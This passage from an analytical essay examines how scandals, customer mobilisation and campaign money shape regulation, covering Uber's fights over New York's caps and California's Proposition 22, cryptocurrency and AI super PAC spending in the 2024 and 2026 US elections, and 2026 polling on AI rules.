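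Even so, the episode suggests that a rule can survive without a scandal to protect it. National governments that had diluted the GDPR when privacy was front-page news defended it when few voters were following. One likely reason is that the law had gained its own defenders. Data protection authorities had publicly objected to the new definition, and many companies had already paid to comply with the old one.

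### How far scandals can go

The GDPR and the Californian act are two of the main successes in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), in which Culpepper and Lee argue that corporate scandals can break companies' hold on policy. In their account, a scandal activates latent opinion by simplifying a complicated subject and letting people see that others are angry too. Someone persistent with a proposal, such as Mactaggart or Schrems, then has to act before the opportunity passes.

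According to Culpepper and Lee, scandals raise support for regulation most on what they call "hard" issues, such as banking, where few people have fixed views. Climate change in the United States is an "easy" issue, because most voters already know what their side thinks. In 2015 reporters revealed that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately since the late 1970s while the company stressed uncertainty in public. When Culpepper and Lee later showed people this story, support for climate regulation rose among British, French and German readers and American Democrats, but not among Republicans.

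Lee acknowledged to the Niskanen Center that if researchers pooled every corporate scandal, the average effect on policy might be neither large nor especially positive. The book examines unusual successes to find out how scandals can change policy. That is a reasonable way to study the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often scandals lead to nothing, which anyone deciding whether to rely on public attention to restrain an industry needs to know.

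The Prospect reviewer suspects that the mechanism may no longer work. He notes that the book's most convincing examples are at least ten years old, and thinks partisan media now make it harder for the public to agree on what a scandal means. California's act is a little more recent, but his worry is plausible. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans.

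Karpf, a media scholar who mostly admires the book, worries that scandals may not reach the public because the very rich have been buying the outlets that would report them. Larry Ellison's family now controls CBS, whose programme *60 Minutes* can turn a corporate scandal into national news. Karpf finds the book's remedies, which include truthfulness ratings for news sites, much too weak. Culpepper concedes to Kempf in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026) that ownership is "a hard problem".

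Both sides can find evidence in Snowden's leaks. The Washington Post and the Guardian broke the story. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Post a few months later, but a trust owns the Guardian. An owner who wanted to bury the story would have needed to control both newspapers.

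## Ride-hailing companies that turned the public to their side

In 2018 the big technology companies decided against a public campaign over privacy in California. Uber, whose app connects passengers with drivers who use their own cars, has often sought public fights, because many of the voters watching are also its customers. Ride-hailing therefore tests the second step, that voters want something different from what the industry wants.

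### Power that comes from customers

Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this advantage platform power. A company has it when so many people rely on its service that politicians hesitate to interfere. The few companies that have it, such as Amazon and Google, are popular and hard to give up as well as large. People depend on their electricity company but don't love it, so they are glad when the state keeps it in check. Lego lacks platform power because people may love it but could do without it. Culpepper and Thelen think politicians go easy on companies like Amazon and Google mainly for fear of annoying their users, and less because of lobbying or threats to invest elsewhere.

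This amends Culpepper's own thesis that business loses power as the public pays more attention to an issue. A company whose customers take its side gains from that attention, so it may prefer a public fight to a quiet one.

Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between a company and its users to break down when the two clearly want different things, as after the Snowden leaks, or when people think about an issue as citizens instead of consumers. In the United States, Uber presented itself as the alternative to local taxi monopolies. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions talked about taxes, which they suspected many Uber drivers of evading. The largest union paid for comic videos in which a character named Poul Uberman praises the service until his mother-in-law, who lives in a nursing home, points out what it is doing to the welfare state. The videos drew 2.4 million views in a country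 of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017, after a new law required taxis to have meters and seat sensors.

This theory is a little too easy to fit to results afterwards, because one can say voters were thinking as consumers whenever Uber wins and as citizens whenever it loses. It is more convincing for Airbnb, the home-rental platform, because anyone can check in advance where its customers vote. Most of them are visitors, so a mayor who restricts Airbnb loses few votes. As the theory would predict, mayors in several countries have regulated it more tightly than Uber.

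Wen, Walker and Yue (2024), in *By the People and for the People*, ran a more systematic test of the effect of mobilising customers. American cities issued 130 bans on ride-hailing between 2009 and 2019. Uber and its main rival, Lyft, responded by asking state legislatures to legalise the service and preempt local rules. The tobacco companies had done much the same, but Uber and Lyft could also get their riders to write to legislators through the app. Wen and colleagues found that mobilising riders made legalisation more likely but also led to stricter rules to protect passengers. Conventional lobbying did not have both effects. The rules were stricter only where riders could edit the message before sending it, which suggests that riders wanted the service but did not share all of the companies' views on safety.

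The double effect was also stronger where legislators faced tougher political competition, as one would expect if they were worried about votes. The companies chose where to mobilise riders, though, and may have chosen places where a fight was already under way. Wen and colleagues used a statistical method meant to correct for this, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

### New York's two caps

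In July 2015 Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, wanted to limit the growth of Uber's fleet to 1% while the city spent a year studying traffic. Engadget's *New York City halts its plan to slow down Uber* (2015) reports that Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app, which showed no cars available and warned that the bill would lead to this. Uber said in television advertisements that the bill would destroy 10,000 jobs. According to Business Insider, the company sent mailings to the constituents of council members who supported the cap, and offered customers free rides to a rally at City Hall.

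On the eve of the council's vote, the city dropped the cap, and Uber accepted a four-month study in return. The Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015) reports that the deal removed the growth limit for the duration of the study.

Riders were probably not the only reason de Blasio dropped the cap. Governor Andrew Cuomo, who was feuding with him, opposed it, and so did the city's comptroller. When an app invites customers to complain, officials also hear only from those who do. But politicians elsewhere felt the same pressure. "Uber had just been kicking our ass in the court of public opinion," a policymaker in Washington, DC, recalls in Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town*.

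Uber's supporters also accused the mayor of doing the taxi industry's bidding, Quartz reported, which is the kind of capture Stigler described. A yellow cab in New York needs a medallion, a licence that the city keeps scarce, and a cap on Uber would have protected medallion owners. So riders may have been resisting capture by one industry while helping another get the rules it wanted. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call Uber's success "challenger capture", in which a newcomer disregards the existing rules and then largely prevails in the fight over new ones. According to *Uber Über Regulation?*, regulators in 77.5% of the 40 largest American cities approved ride-hailing despite opposition from taxi owners.

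The city's study, published in January 2016, did not attribute most of the slowdown in Manhattan's traffic to ride-hailing, and the cap seemed to have been abandoned. But on 8 August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 to pause most new hire-car licences for a year. It also told the city's taxi commission to set minimum pay for app drivers. Uber lost this time, even though it campaigned again and stressed that yellow cabs often refused to stop for Black and Hispanic New Yorkers.

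By 2018 the number of hire cars in the city had risen to more than 100,000, from about 63,000 in 2015, which made the complaint about traffic more believable. Riders also had much less to lose from a freeze. A cap in 2015 would have stopped a service that was still spreading, but by 2018 there were plenty of cars and nobody was proposing to remove any.

Drivers had also become central to the debate. The price of a medallion had fallen from over $1 million to under $200,000, ruining drivers who had borrowed to buy one, and several taxi and hire-car drivers in financial trouble had died by suicide. Many app drivers were complaining about their pay. Uber had been able to present the 2015 dispute as riders against taxi owners, but that was harder now that its own drivers were also asking for help. Uber's reputation had also suffered after a year of scandals in which its founder, Travis Kalanick,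 resigned as chief executive.

Evidence from one city is not enough to determine which of these changes mattered most. The 2018 vote was also only partly a victory for the public over an industry, since a freeze on new licences benefits everyone who already has one.

### Proposition 22

In September 2019 California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 5, which treats a worker as an employee unless the company can prove three things. One is that the work falls outside the company's usual business, which is hard for Uber to prove about its drivers. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, sick leave, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries at work.

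Less than two weeks before the bill passed, Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash each set aside $30 million for a ballot measure in case legislators refused to compromise. Mactaggart had used the same kind of threat to get his privacy law a year earlier. This time the legislators refused, so the companies wrote Proposition 22, which exempted app-based drivers from the new law. Meanwhile, they kept treating drivers as contractors, and in August 2020 a court ruled that Uber and Lyft were breaking the law. Both companies said they might suspend their services in the state.

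The companies raised $205.4 million and their opponents, mostly unions, raised $18.9 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*. That is about $21 for each vote in favour and $2.70 for each vote against. Proposition 22 passed in November 2020 with 58.6% of the vote.

The Los Angeles Times article *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020) describes a campaign built around drivers, many of them from ethnic minorities, who said they needed flexible work. The companies sent messages to customers through their apps, and The Markup (2020) obtained screenshots of messages that drivers had received while working. The state branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, endorsed the ballot measure. The branch's president ran a public affairs firm that the campaign had paid $85,000.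 Opponents said the companies were writing their own exemption from the law.

The campaign also promised drivers 120% of the minimum wage, but only for "engaged time", from accepting a request to completing it. At the 2021 minimum wage of $14, a driver engaged for 40 minutes of an hour would be guaranteed 1.2 × $14 × 40/60 = $11.20, plus 30 cents a mile towards running the car. An employee would normally be owed $14 for the whole hour, plus expenses. Drivers could earn more than the guarantee, but voters would have struggled to find out what drivers actually earned. IVN's *After Gig Companies’ Proposition 22 Win, Labor Groups Vow Challenges* reports that rival studies put it anywhere from $5.64 to $27.58 an hour. The state's nonpartisan analyst said that most made $11 to $16 after expenses.

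The measure was also very hard to change. Any amendment had to further its purpose and win seven-eighths of each chamber, or 70 of the 80 Assembly members and 35 of the 40 senators. A judge struck the whole measure down in August 2021, but an appeals court restored most of it in March 2023. The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. Liu (2024), in *Castellanos v. State of California*, wrote that the constitution lets voters, as well as the legislature, make law on compensation for injured workers. He left open whether the limits on amendment were valid.

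The appeals court had removed a provision that obstructed collective bargaining, and in 2025 the legislature gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft accepted the unionisation right as part of a deal that also cut their insurance costs.

### Persuaded by money, or given what they wanted?

Proposition 22 may have passed because the companies spent heavily on the campaign, or because Californians liked the service and voted to keep it.

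Only the first would be capture. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the companies' intent and action are beyond doubt, since they drafted the measure and paid for it. The dispute is over whether they turned policy away from the public interest. If voters understood the terms and preferred cheap, plentiful rides, the companies wrote the law but the public chose it. If the measure passed because advertising left voters with a false idea of what drivers would get, then the companies' money did turn the law away from what the public wanted. (An informed majority can still treat drivers unfairly, but that is a different complaint.)

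Capitol Weekly's *An early-voting survey of the ballot propositions* asked people who had already voted by post how they would characterise their vote.

| | Voted yes | Voted no |
|---|---|---|
| **Ensuring that the companies can continue** | 53% | 13% |
| **Ensuring that drivers can earn livable wages** | 40% | 78% |
| **Don't know** | 7% | 9% |

If that 40% held for everyone who voted yes, the measure would have failed had a little over a third of that 40% voted no. Paul Mitchell, who conducted the survey, thought the companies had "co-opted the best message of the no side". But these voters were not necessarily confused, since someone could reasonably think that drivers would do better with a modest guarantee than with no work at all. The survey also offered only two reasons to choose from, and early voters leaned heavily Democratic.

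Opinion polls give some support to the second reading. In mid-September, 39% of likely voters were in favour, 36% were against and 25% were undecided. By late October, after weeks of saturation advertising, the figures were 46%, 42% and 12%, so both sides had gained about equally. The final result is consistent with nearly all the remaining undecided voters choosing yes. Mark DiCamillo, who ran these polls, pointed out that undecided voters usually prefer to leave things as they are, which here meant voting yes. On the tobacco companies' Proposition 188, it had meant voting no. Voters have also shown little sign of regret. In September 2021, 59% said they would vote yes again, according to Protect App-Based Drivers and Services (2022), although this is the companies' own campaign group.

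The county results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the public was defending a service it depended on. Support reached 70% in rural counties such as Shasta and Glenn, far from the companies' main markets. ABC7 News' *Only 1 San Francisco neighborhood voted to support Prop 22* (2020) reports that San Francisco, where Uber and Lyft have their headquarters, was one of only eight counties to vote no. Rural conservatives may have been voting against labour regulation in general, and county totals can't show how riders voted.

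Money alone does not win such votes, as Proposition 188 showed. In 2022 the backers of two Californian gambling measures raised $301 million and lost both. But their opponents had $162 million, while the opponents of Proposition 22 had too little to answer most of the advertising for it.

The companies had also helped to create the choice that voters faced. They had ignored Assembly Bill 5, so the arrangement it was meant to end was still the familiar one on election day, and they warned that a no vote might cost people the service. New York's experience suggests that this warning was exaggerated, but not baseless. Uber and Lyft kept operating there after the city's minimum pay rule took effect in 2019, though they began to restrict when drivers could log on. (A pay rule also demands less of a company than making every driver an employee.)

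The evidence fits a mix of the two readings. Many voters wanted to keep the service, and the campaign probably won over others by making the pay guarantee sound better than it was. It is unclear whether it won enough votes this way to decide the result.

To help answer that question, researchers could give a random half of a sample of voters a short, neutral explanation of engaged time and of what employees receive, and then ask everyone how they would vote. Much lower support among those who read it would favour the first reading. Researchers could also compare similar voters on either side of a boundary between television markets where the companies had advertised at different rates, or ask whether regular riders were more likely to vote yes than other people with the same politics. A survey taken now would be less useful, because opinion of the companies may have changed. *Beyond Riding*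 (2025) cites research by Healy and Pekarek finding that consumers were becoming less favourable to platforms.

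## Campaign money on a quiet issue and a loud one

Uber and Lyft could campaign in the open because many voters liked their service. Cryptocurrency companies had fewer happy customers to call on, and the exchange FTX had collapsed in 2022, so in the 2024 elections they spent heavily on candidates and said very little about cryptocurrency. In 2026 AI investors and executives copied the tactic, but by then many voters were worried about AI. Comparing the two elections helps show how voters' attention to an issue changes what campaign money can do. The comparison is rough, because 2024 was a good year for Republicans and 2026 was a very bad one.

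### Fairshake's method

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main election fund, is a super PAC, so it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Most of its money came from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and two sister committees spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who oppose the rules the industry wants, and giving generously to allies and potential allies in both parties.

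The advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. In California's Senate primary in March 2024, Fairshake spent about $10 million attacking the character of Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman close to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic. Porter lost the primary. In Ohio, the network spent about $40 million to help Bernie Moreno, a Republican, who unseated Sherrod Brown, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee.

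Few voters would choose a senator based on cryptocurrency policy, so advertisements about it would have persuaded hardly anyone and might have made people ask who was paying for them. Other legislators already knew who was paying, so the industry could threaten them without drawing more public attention to the issue.

A few defeats can influence a whole legislature. Suppose a congresswoman thinks there is a 5% chance that the fund will attack her if she opposes the industry, and that an attack would reduce her vote share by 4 points. Her expected loss from opposing the industry is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. If no voter will notice how she votes on cryptocurrency, even that small loss is enough to make her side with the industry, and the fund never has to spend anything on her.

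Now suppose that siding with the industry would lose her 0.5 points with her voters. The chance of an attack would have to exceed 12.5% for the threat to outweigh that loss, since 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. If her voters also dislike the industry so much that learning who paid for the attack halves the damage, the chance would have to exceed 25%.

### The cryptocurrency laws of 2025

Roughly nine in ten of the candidates Fairshake supported won, but many of them were in safe seats. The two best-known candidates it opposed both lost, but they also faced other obstacles. Porter finished third, behind a Republican and Adam Schiff, a Democrat who had long led the polls. Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Donald Trump won by 11. Fairshake's $40 million may have mattered in a race that close, but nobody can show that it did.

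Congress then gave the industry much of what it wanted. In April 2025 Congress repealed a rule that would have made some cryptocurrency platforms report their customers' transactions to the tax authorities. In July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The act protects customers by making issuers hold safe assets worth as much as the tokens they sold, but it also gives stablecoins official standing. The same month, the House passed a broader bill to move much of the oversight of cryptocurrency from the Securities and Exchange Commission to a smaller agency the industry preferred.

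Brown's defeat probably explains little of this. In May 2024, six months before he lost, 71 House Democrats voted for an earlier version of the broader bill, and 78 voted for the later version in July 2025. His defeat removed a committee chairman, but Republicans won 53 Senate seats and would have taken over the committee even if he had won Ohio. Trump had promised the industry friendlier treatment, and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race.

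The money may have mattered more among Senate Democrats. Republicans could not pass the GENIUS Act alone because it needed 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and 18 Democrats voted for the final version. Democrats had blocked it in early May 2025, when many of them were objecting to the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses, but within two weeks enough of them changed their votes to let it proceed. Ruben Gallego of Arizona, whose 2024 campaign Fairshake had supported with about $10 million, was one of the objectors who later voted for it. But senators had won some changes to the text in the meantime, and some may have preferred a federal law to none. The threat of Fairshake's spending could also have influenced members before anyone voted, since Porter's defeat came two months before the House vote of May 2024. On this evidence, Fairshake probably helped the industry get Democratic votes,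 but the change of president and of Senate majority helped it more.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had also funded Fairshake, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that preempts state laws. The industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

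A rival network, Public First, which favours stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. Its donors include Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Fairshake had faced no comparable opponent in 2024.

Sledge counted $50.7 million from the two networks in the 2026 primaries. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put their general election spending at $8.5 million four days before the vote. Later totals are higher because they include other groups and the final days. Stan cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that side with the industry and $44.4 million from groups that want tighter control of AI. Even the larger total is only about 2% of the more than $4 billion that The Intercept reports for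 advertising in House and Senate races.

### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

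Leading the Future modeled both its fund and its advertising on Fairshake's. One advertisement attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, because of its contracts with the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had left the company over that work. This attack suited a Democratic primary far better than an argument for lighter AI regulation would have.

Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

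Leading the Future defeated its target but still got a congressman who wants regulation. A legislator could take the result as a warning not to write a law like the RAISE Act, but she could equally conclude that supporting such laws is safe as long as the industry hasn't singled her out. The result was discouraging for Public First too, since its candidate lost even though it spent nearly twice as much as its rival. When every serious candidate promises to regulate AI, money can influence who wins without changing the policy much.

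### Results by party

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Its largest spending in a contested race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent in South Carolina's Senate race. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

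*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) calls this the only competitive race the network entered. Gage counts three, all of which the network lost. The table covers the general election candidates she names and leaves out Leading the Future's winners in safe seats.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by Leading the Future** | 1 won (Moskowitz) | 3 lost (Graham, Flint, Buckhout) |
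| **Supported by Public First** | 4 won (Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener) | 1 won (Ricketts), 4 lost (De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer) |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In one Florida district, where the networks supported opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. These results follow party much more closely than either network's position on AI. The cases are few, and some can't be used to judge the swing (Scott Wiener ran in San Francisco, where no Republican had a chance). But if hostility to AI money had been the main influence, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, and there is little sign that they did.

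The 2026 midterms swung heavily to the Democrats. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, puts the national result just over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, interprets the result as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined.

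Some of the evidence that AI hurt Republicans does not account for this swing. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it went to press were AI "boosters". It concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. But that conclusion requires a comparison with the Republicans who survived. If most of them were boosters too, the figure shows only that Republicans lost. The list of 15 was also incomplete, since Democrats went on to gain more than 40 House seats.

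Two groups campaigning against AI companies, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, targeted ten candidates between them, all of whom lost. Gage warns that most were Republicans, so here too the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing towards Democrats. One of the ten, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, was a Democratic incumbent, so the swing cannot explain his defeat, though many local causes could.

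The cryptocurrency industry's spending in 2026 is a better comparison because it took place under the same national conditions as the AI spending. According to the headline of a Gizmodo article that Gage cites, both industries' spending backfired. If spending on the quieter issue also did badly, that strengthens the case that the swing, rather than hostility to AI, explains Leading the Future's losses.

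### Did AI decide votes?

Four days before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported a New York Times and Siena poll that let people name any issue. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important in deciding their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. In a Reuters and Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. But Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

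These figures need not conflict, because the questions were very different. The exit poll raised the subject, and a voter can call several things a major factor even if none of them changed her vote. The open question misses a voter who names the economy partly because she blames data centres for her electricity bill. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI mattered in roughly this way, through concern about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the wealthy.

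Hashim concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale says many factors appear to have driven the results, and describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates from both parties campaigned on. Others give AI a larger role. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd district, which could well be one of Hashim's exceptions.

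Campaigns evidently thought the subject would help them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis finding that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, according to Hashim and colleagues. Campaigns can misjudge voters, but they chose to spend this money on technology when they could have spent it on other subjects.

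Local ballot measures give the clearest evidence of what voters wanted, because voters decide each issue separately. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 measures about data centres, in ten states. Campaigners usually seek a vote where they expect to win, so the same measures might have done worse elsewhere. Still, a Gallup poll in May had found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own area. But neighbours can see and hear a data centre, so voting to keep one out does not show that the same people would vote against a senator over rules for testing AI models.

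### Whether hostility made the money less useful

Sledge's strongest evidence that public hostility changed the industry's tactics is that, by late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Fairshake, by contrast, had put about $40 million into a single contested Senate race. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the AI networks had realised how far the public had turned against AI.

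Even a popular industry may have good reason to spend on safe seats, however. Sledge himself suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim may be to win a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation. Fairshake also supported many candidates who were certain to win. Money may go further in primaries, which attract fewer voters and less advertising than general elections. In a safe district, the primary also usually decides who gets the seat. The general election strategy is therefore weak evidence of hostility by itself.

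Leading the Future was also losing donors. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and an adviser to Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin compare this with Fairshake, which also attracted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan choices. Transformer's own coverage reportedly helped cause the staff backlash, so it is not a detached observer. Trouble with donors cannot be the whole explanation, because the network still had more than $20 million to spend.

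Better-funded opposition probably also mattered. In Gage's totals, groups that wanted tighter control of AI outspent the industry's side by about 60%. A candidate attacked by Leading the Future could now hope for help, which makes the threat less frightening whatever voters think. Google's opposition to the internet copyright bills discussed earlier similarly gave the public a rich ally. But this explanation is not fully separate from public concern. Hashim and Irwin think that AI safety donors, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, mobilised partly in response to Leading the Future. A campaign for AI regulation is also easier to fund when voters already favour regulation.

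Other signs show more directly that the industry's support had become a burden. Andrews's advertisements portrayed Graham as caring more about promoting data centres than lowering people's living costs. Fairshake's opponents in 2024 could have said that cryptocurrency companies were funding Moreno, but few Ohioans would have cared. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, an odd choice for a fund that set out to discourage regulation. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

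Yet Graham's defeat does not prove that the money hurt her. Rouhandeh (2026) writes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the industry gave her so much because it was desperate to keep its allies, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI. A fund that rushes to back candidates in trouble will have a poor record even if its advertisements help them.

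Win rates are a poor measure of a tactic meant to frighten people who are not on the ballot. In September 2026, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that neither party was willing to take advantage of widespread distrust of AI companies. Their reluctance might have come from Leading the Future's money or from the parties' other ties to the industry. By November many Democrats were attacking data centres, though that took less courage than promising strict rules for OpenAI.

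Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after the election. He may be right even if the Democratic swing caused all the losses, because the effect on legislators depends on what they believe the money did. Fairshake gained its reputation partly from defeating Porter, who was probably losing anyway, and Leading the Future could lose its reputation in races that advertising could not have won. The evidence favours a limited version of Sledge's claim: public hostility made the industry's money less useful as a threat and a liability for some recipients, but it probably did not decide most of the races in which that money lost.

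### When an AI company funds the other side

Radio reporters Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, say the spending reflects political divisions within the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives those divisions less weight. It includes Anthropic, along with OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, in a small group that has given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. It argues that they are all paying for influence over their own regulation.

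Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit associated with Public First, by Gage's count, and Sledge reports that the company barred the use of its money on elections. That restriction may limit election spending less than it appears to. If the nonprofit would otherwise have spent $5 million from other donors on educating the public about AI policy, Anthropic's gift frees that $5 million for other purposes, possibly including elections. Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers also gave directly to Public First's super PACs.

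A company that asks for stricter regulation of its own industry may believe the technology is dangerous, as Anthropic says it does. It may also expect to cope with the rules better than its smaller rivals, which was the suspicion about Philip Morris and the tobacco act of 2009. Leading the Future makes this second argument when it says regulation entrenches incumbents. But OpenAI is as much an incumbent as Anthropic, and its president, Brockman, was funding the campaign for lighter rules. If strict rules reliably protected the leading AI companies, he would have had a good reason to support them. He may have thought the cost to OpenAI would exceed any advantage over smaller firms. Andreessen and Horowitz, for their part, invest in many young companies that an entry barrier could hurt.

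To show that this is capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show both that Anthropic intended to influence policy, which is plain, and that the money moved the rules away from the public interest. Whether it did depends on details such as which companies the rules cover, how much compliance costs, and whether a small firm building a less powerful model is exempt.

Competition between rich donors can still help voters, but only where the donors disagree, because each side then has a reason to publicise what the other is asking for. Gage notes that three of the six factions she identifies in AI politics, including AI Ethics, had no super PAC money in 2026. If a rule would benefit both OpenAI and Anthropic, neither has a commercial reason to pay for advertisements against it.

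## AI laws in the states, Congress and Brussels

Hashim doubted that AI had decided many votes in November 2026. Polls from that year help explain why, since most Americans wanted stricter rules for AI but very few ranked it among the country's biggest problems. Politicians and officials have still made many decisions about AI since 2024. Some were front-page news and others were made in drafting groups and standards committees, which allows a comparison of how the industry did in each setting.

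### Wanting rules and voting on them

In the summer of 2026, 68% of American adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). In an autumn poll, 64% of people thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

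Support looks very different when respondents have to weigh AI against other issues. The table's first and third rows come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the second from Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), and the last two from Echelon Insights (2026).

| What people said | AI | For comparison |
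|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on AI are important | 91% | |
| They prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails | 71% | |
| It is among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| It is one of the two biggest issues facing the country | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| It is the biggest issue facing the country | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |

The top rows concern the second step of the argument, that voters and the industry want different things, and the bottom rows concern the third, that voters will vote on the issue. A question about guardrails alone leaves out that people at the polling station choose between candidates who each take positions on many issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in Gallup's October poll.

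Legislators' beliefs about voters matter as much as voters' actual views. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. AI or data centres were named by 6%, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. A legislator whose advisers don't expect AI to be among voters' main concerns would see little electoral risk in siding with an AI company, at least on a subject that stayed out of the news.

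Public concern also depends on the kind of AI risk. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, describes a July survey of 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a centrist think tank. Their greatest concern was online predators harming children, ahead of even the rising cost of living. Scams and the misuse of personal data also ranked high. The pace of AI development was in the bottom half, and competition with China came last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center likewise found that people expected AI to do the most harm to privacy, children's safety online and jobs.

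Many people worry about losing control of AI, but this is probably less pressing to them than other concerns. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. In Whittaker's survey, 84% supported safety standards for the most powerful models. So a bill on catastrophic risk starts with plenty of support, but few voters are likely to check how its wording changes.

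### Data centres and the politicians who changed their minds

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of adults opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while the share who wanted more AI regulation did not change. Frequent AI users generally view the technology more favourably, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

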